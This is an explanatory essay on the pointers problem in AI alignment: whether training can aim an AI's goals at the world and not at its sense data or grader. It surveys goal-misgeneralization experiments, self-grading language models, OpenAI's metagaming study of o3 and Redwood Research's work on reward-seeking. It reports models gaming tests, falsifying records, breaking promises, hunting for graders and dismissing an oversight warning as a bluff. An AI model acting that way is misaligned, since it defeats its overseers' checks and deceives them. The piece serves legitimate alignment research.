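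The resulting adult cares about the actual dog and would not accept a film of it as a replacement. Most people would also refuse to press a button that gave them pleasure if pressing it killed someone they loved. Some mechanism must have produced these motives from sensory reward in billions of people. Turner and Pope want alignment researchers to find out how it works. Turner thinks the human example is better evidence than the comparison with evolution in item 16, because a child's brain changes through many small updates within one lifetime, as a neural network does in training.

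Humans show that sensory reward can produce goals about more than sense data. Yudkowsky had already granted this, and denies only that anyone can choose what those goals are about. Turner and Pope do not claim that they can. They hope someone will master alignment well enough to build an AI that makes diamonds and then, by adjusting the process, one that presses green buttons forever.

Defenders of their approach point out that no bird can lift a ton, yet the aerodynamics that let birds fly also make much more powerful aircraft possible. The analogy is a good reason to study the human mechanism and to expect that a method exists, but people had watched birds for thousands of years before anyone could build an aeroplane.

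The example is also awkward for anyone who wants to control what an AI cares about. Turner describes human values as inner alignment failures relative to the human reward system, since people do not simply pursue the signals that trained them. That supports his claim about reward, but it also means that the person came to care about the dog without anyone intending it, and that a child who grew up with a horse might have cared about horses instead. This fits Yudkowsky's remark that such goals can arise "by accident".

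People also pursue sensations for their own sake. Some take MDMA to feel more love or empathy, and contraception lets couples enjoy sex without having children. One critic of Turner and Pope compares contraception to an AI chief executive whose reward is the company's stock price. The AI builds up the company while it is weak, then takes over the ticker that displays the price once it is powerful enough. The comparison is contestable, because someone who only ever wanted the pleasure abandons no goal by using contraception. Still, more capable people have found more ways to separate a pleasant sensation from what used to cause it, and a more capable AI might do the same.

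Another objection is that humans often care little about beings much weaker than themselves. Defenders reply that parents love their children and that some people care deeply about animals. They find this variation encouraging because a modest amount of selection makes a large difference. Picking the kindest person out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of selection (2¹⁰ is 1,024). But this doesn't show that the trend would continue far beyond the human range, and selecting people by their behaviour might favour the people best at faking kindness.

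Christiano thinks animal breeding resembles machine learning more closely than natural selection does, because breeders choose the traits they want. If people were bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he expects they would quite likely have both traits, at least within the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people ran the programme, he thinks it might not break down until far beyond current human abilities. This is a thought experiment, but it is more relevant to control than the dog example because someone chooses the target.

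### Language as the pointer

Some critics give a simpler answer to item 19, that language and visual data supply the pointers. A model trained on human writing and pictures learns what floors are, and people can then refer to a floor with the word. One version adds that developers can train on data about human values early, before the system can deceive anyone.

Language makes it much easier to specify a target than it was for the designers of Arbital's diamond maximiser. But a model can understand the word "floor" perfectly and still have some other goal. Text is also sense data, and it records what people say about floors, so here too a model could learn either to report the truth or to predict what a human would say. Like Turner's argument about bananas, the proposal to train early depends on the first goals being the right ones and lasting.

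### Opinion at DeepMind in 2022

Eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, rated every item on Yudkowsky's list in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). They gave their own views, not the company's. The survey lists the arguments that drew the most agreement, disagreement and controversy, and item 19 is not on any of those lists.

The survey printed two comments on this item. One respondent answered "unclear". They agreed that there was no principled way to point a system at particular things, but noted that there were also no great examples of trying and failing, and did not think high confidence in failure was justified. The other agreed with the item, apart from "the shard theory objection to the strict reading".

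The survey labelled item 19 "Pointers problem" and summarised it as the lack of any known way to make a system point at particular things in the environment. This summary states the method claim but omits the contrast with sense data, and some respondents read only the summaries. Item 18, on the lack of a reliable signal of whether an output is aligned, was the closest to the observation claim and was among the items with the most agreement. The team also noted that people often agreed with a statement while doubting that it mattered much for the risk, and the ratings did not separate agreement from importance. The survey's organiser later guessed that opinion on the team had stayed about the same or moved somewhat towards disagreement, but had not repeated the survey.

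### Does item 19 add anything?

In April 2026, the LessWrong post *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* compared item 19 to the complaint that language models "just" predict the next word. Its writer imagined an AI building a vast structure around the sun while a sceptic asked whether it was really only optimising its sensory data. A commenter replied that no publicly known technique gives good reason to believe it instils preferences about the world rather than sense data, let alone about a chosen part of the world. The writer conceded that the section attacked a straw man and agreed to remove it, but still found the argument weak.

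A second commenter pointed out that coding models had become less likely to delete failing tests to get a clean result, which suggests that developers can shift a model's preferences towards the truth. The first commenter then narrowed his claim. He leaned towards expecting future superintelligences to have goals about the world, but said that nobody knows what goals current models have or can reliably steer them. The second commenter agreed but said that items 17 and 25 of Yudkowsky's list already cover this. He thought item 19 was wrong to add that there is a special theoretical difficulty in directing an AI's goals at the world rather than at sense data. He saw no reason why training should systematically favour goals about sense data.

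One possible reason comes from Christiano's argument about the reporter. Engineers can score a system only on what they can observe, so when appearance and reality differ during training and the engineers don't notice, a system that aims at the appearance scores better. The strength of this bias depends on how often such cases occur and what the system learns from them.

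## Experiments on what trained models pursue

Suppose the floor-cleaning robot finishes training with an almost perfect record. It may want clean floors or high scores from the ceiling camera, or it may just have habits that happened to score well, such as driving towards brown patches. To tell these robots apart, an experiment needs a situation where they would act differently, such as a room with a brown rug or a covered camera lens. A robot that only has habits keeps following them when they no longer help the floor or the score. A robot that wants high scores changes what it does when it learns that the scoring has changed, while a robot that wants clean floors keeps cleaning.

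### An agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for touching the coin. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

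An agent that wanted to reach the wall would have behaved the same way, so the experimenters also built levels whose end wall the agent could pass through. It reached that wall 114 times and kept moving right every time. The critic, the part of the network that estimates how much reward is coming, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin did not noticeably change them.

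The agent's goal was therefore neither the coin nor the reward, which fits Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. The result also supports the method claim, because a reward that tracked the coin perfectly still did not produce an agent that went for coins. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A program that chose randomly among rightward moves got it in 55.50 per cent, and the agent's small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava.

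Engineers who know which two goals an agent might confuse can design training levels that separate them. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues scattered coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and their agent then found coins wherever they were placed.

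But this remedy cannot separate a task from its grade. Training rewards the grade, so a competent agent that pursues the grade will never score worse in training than one that pursues the task itself. CoinRun also cannot test item 19's contrast between the world and sense data, because a coin in a video game is no different from a picture of a coin.

### Models that grade their own work

Africa and Ting tested their wireheading lemma by letting language models set their own reward. They used two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. A formula called ROUGE, which measures how far a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary, supplied the true grade for the summaries. Each model trained for 500 rounds under each of three conditions:

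- In the control condition, the reward was the true grade.
- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer between 0 and 1, but the reward was still the true grade.
- In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's own grade was the reward.

The honest and selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from what the reward depended on. On summaries, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the self-grade was the reward and about 0.55 when the self-grade had no effect on the reward. So more than half of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, and control over the reward added about 0.37.

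The effect varied with the task. Inflation was only about 0.20 on film reviews, and Mistral still got 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

The lemma predicts this outcome for an agent that maximises reward, but a much simpler process would also produce it. In each round the model writes an answer and then a number. A high number brings a high reward, so the learning algorithm makes high numbers more likely in the next round. This would happen even in a model with no representation of what the number is for. Telling the trained model that low numbers now earn more reward, and checking whether it switched without further training, would reveal more about its motive. Africa and Ting report no such test.

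The experiment is an easy case for the observation claim, because a self-awarded grade is about the worst score anyone could choose. Maximising it produced bad summaries and harmed nobody. The experiment does not show whether the best known scores would also fail if a far more capable system maximised them.

### Reasoning about graders during training

Large models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers another source of evidence. In March 2026 OpenAI published *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, in which Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examine the training of o3, a reasoning model from 2025. They studied a period of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve capabilities and came before any safety training. They define "metagaming" as reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model is working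 in.

Metagaming increased during this stretch, in tests of both alignment and engineering skill. On the alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although it had not trained on tests of that kind. It also searched its working files for a grader more often. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because metagaming rose steadily even in a test where the model's reasoning length hardly changed. OpenAI saw the same trend in more recent training runs.

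The later safety training had uneven effects. In a test that pressed the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of samples and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had acquired better reasons for behaving well or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. In another test, where the model learned that a high score would block its deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent and misaligned actions from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent.

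One critic thought the concept of metagaming was confused, because a model sees only text and cannot know which considerations its testers regard as outside the scenario. The critic added that any capable reader will wonder where a text came from. One of the researchers replied that the study had explicitly said metagaming was not harmful in itself. He agreed that the concept needed sharpening, but thought some cases were clear, such as a model that decides against cheating because a monitor might be watching.

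Thinking about a grader is also different from wanting its approval, since a model can consider what the grader rewards and then ignore it. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a post about the same training run, comes closer to testing what the model prefers. The model has to output a number, and a field in the prompt hints that odd numbers earn reward, contrary to the direct instruction. A version of o3 from late in capabilities training followed the hint more often than either an early version or the o3 that OpenAI released.

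The late version ignored the hint when the field had a label such as "cost" or "loss", so it was not simply responding to a conspicuous clue. It could decode a hint written in Brainfuck, a notoriously unreadable programming language, purely by reasoning. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned and unwanted. It also sometimes followed the hint after being warned that a person would review its reasoning, and in some of these cases it wrote that the warning was probably a bluff.

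A commenter took this as evidence that the model wanted reward on the current task and little else, since a model with a secret long-term aim would be foolish to expose itself over an odd number. The post's author disagreed, arguing that the model had not yet had any safety training and so had little reason to think exposure would harm it, and that developers were unlikely to retrain a model extensively over such a small offence. The author wrote of the model's motive that "we can't tell what it is".

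The commenter also thought that safety training had mostly stopped the behaviour in the released o3 for the right reasons. The author replied that o3 still games its tests in real use and behaves better partly because it recognises when someone is testing its alignment.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A capable model may treat any statement about grading in its prompt as a trick, so Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (July 2026) changed models' beliefs through extra training in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The study is joint work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. For each belief, the researchers generated about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained a model to predict their text. The documents describe what someone prefers but never show an AI acting on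 that preference, so the model cannot simply copy such behaviour from them.

A single new belief would not be enough. If a model learns that the grader likes double quotation marks in code and starts using them, it may have inferred that users like them too. The researchers therefore gave each model two opposing beliefs, for example that the grader wants double quotation marks and the developer wants single ones. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. If R is the share of programs that mostly use double quotation marks, the measure is:

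gap = R(grader wants double, developer wants single) − R(grader wants single, developer wants double)

A model that only follows its habits writes the same code in both cases, so its gap is about 0. The gap approaches 1 if the model always follows the grader and −1 if it always follows the developer.

The study used three such style choices and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European Union law. To check the measure, the researchers trained three models to please one known party each. On short Python problems, the measure identified the right party every time. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that model and to the starting model's own lean towards the grader. That is plausible, but errors towards the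 grader matter most for their conclusion.

They then applied the measure to four versions of o3 from different points in its capabilities training, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early version to the late one, while the gaps between the other parties changed much less. The growth was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on some other tasks.

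The researchers also used the method to test whether the model would stay honest when honesty kept it from finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its work only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
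|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken promises at a similar rate before reading the documents, so they did not teach it to do so. It largely stopped once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. In a second test, on falsifying records, the difference was again small for the early version and large for the late one.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. In the version based on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the original to 86. In the version based on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, it rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing them would not explain the increase.

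This is better evidence about motives than Africa and Ting's experiment, because the models' behaviour changed with their beliefs about the grader. It supports the method claim, since nobody at OpenAI set out to make o3 care about its grader. It also weakens Turner's objection that making an AI care about reward is just as hard as making it care about the world, because ordinary training unintentionally moved o3 some way towards caring about reward.

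But the grader's judgement is not sense data. The late model could not observe the grader, so it was acting on beliefs about a latent part of its environment. Its behaviour was directed at something beyond its inputs, though not at anything its developers had chosen.

The result comes from only one training run and mostly short programming tasks. The method took a lot of adjustment to work, so a gap of zero on a new model might only mean the documents had failed. If the documents about the grader were more persuasive than the others, they could have inflated the gap at every stage, though this would not explain why the gap grew. Readers added that a model has little reason to respect a company directive about quotation marks, and that safety training might lead it to side with the developer. The effect of safety training is uncertain, because the original gpt-oss-120b leaned towards the grader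 even though OpenAI had given it safety training. One of the researchers agreed with another reader that fake documents may stop working on more capable models.

The critic of metagaming raised a broader objection. He used the latest models almost daily to design and write software, and hardly ever saw them cheat. He did see habits, such as verbal tics, that continued after he made clear he disliked them, whereas a model trying to please whoever judged it would have dropped them.

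A researcher on the study replied that models fairly often game their tests in ordinary coding work, and that the July results show them adapting to what they believe the grader wants. The critic accepted those results and said he meant that such behaviour depends on context. The researcher thought this was much weaker than what the critic had first seemed to claim. That weaker claim is close to the position of Højmark and colleagues, who treat reward-seeking as something a model does on particular kinds of input, not as a fixed trait.

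Models have also shown interest in graders outside studies designed to look for it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that OpenAI agents involved in a July incident seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how their scorer worked.

### Why one training record fits several motives

Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to get something else. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, writing with Buck Shlegeris, explains why success in training cannot settle which it is. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, they argue that a motive gains influence over a model to the extent that it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. Suppose a coding model earns reward for passing tests and for pleasing a reward model,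 and that some of the tests are wrong. At least three kinds of model could earn the maximum:

- One wants reward, so it passes every test, including the wrong ones.
- Another has a distant aim of its own and, like Christiano's chair-stacking robot, scores well in order to keep its influence.
- A third has a bundle of separate motives, perhaps one for passing tests and another for pleasing the reward model, which together produce the same behaviour.

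A model that wants to write the code its developers intended will fail the incorrect tests and score lower. Training on a flawed score therefore favours the three unintended kinds of model over the intended one, but does not favour any of the three over the others.

Mallen's account connects the observation claim to the method claim. On that account, a flaw in the score can do damage even if Turner is right that a well-trained model would not maximise its score, because the flaw puts the motive developers want at a disadvantage during training.

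Training may still produce the intended motive. It never pushes a model to the maximum score, and many current models probably never try some of the cheats that would have raised their scores. Models are also trained first on human writing, and developers can describe the intended motive to them at length. Inoculation prompting, another remedy, changes the instructions during training to permit what the score rewards, so that a model can exploit a bad test without learning to disobey.

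Developers could also look for the motive after training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* discusses "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control of its own reward inside a sealed environment. A model that wants reward now should accept, even if it knows the developers may then not release it. A model with the intended motive should refuse, but so should one that wants to stay in use or has a long-term plan. The test also fails if the model does not believe the offer. If developers train models until they refuse, they may get models that distrust such offers or care more about being deployed, which would be harder to detect.
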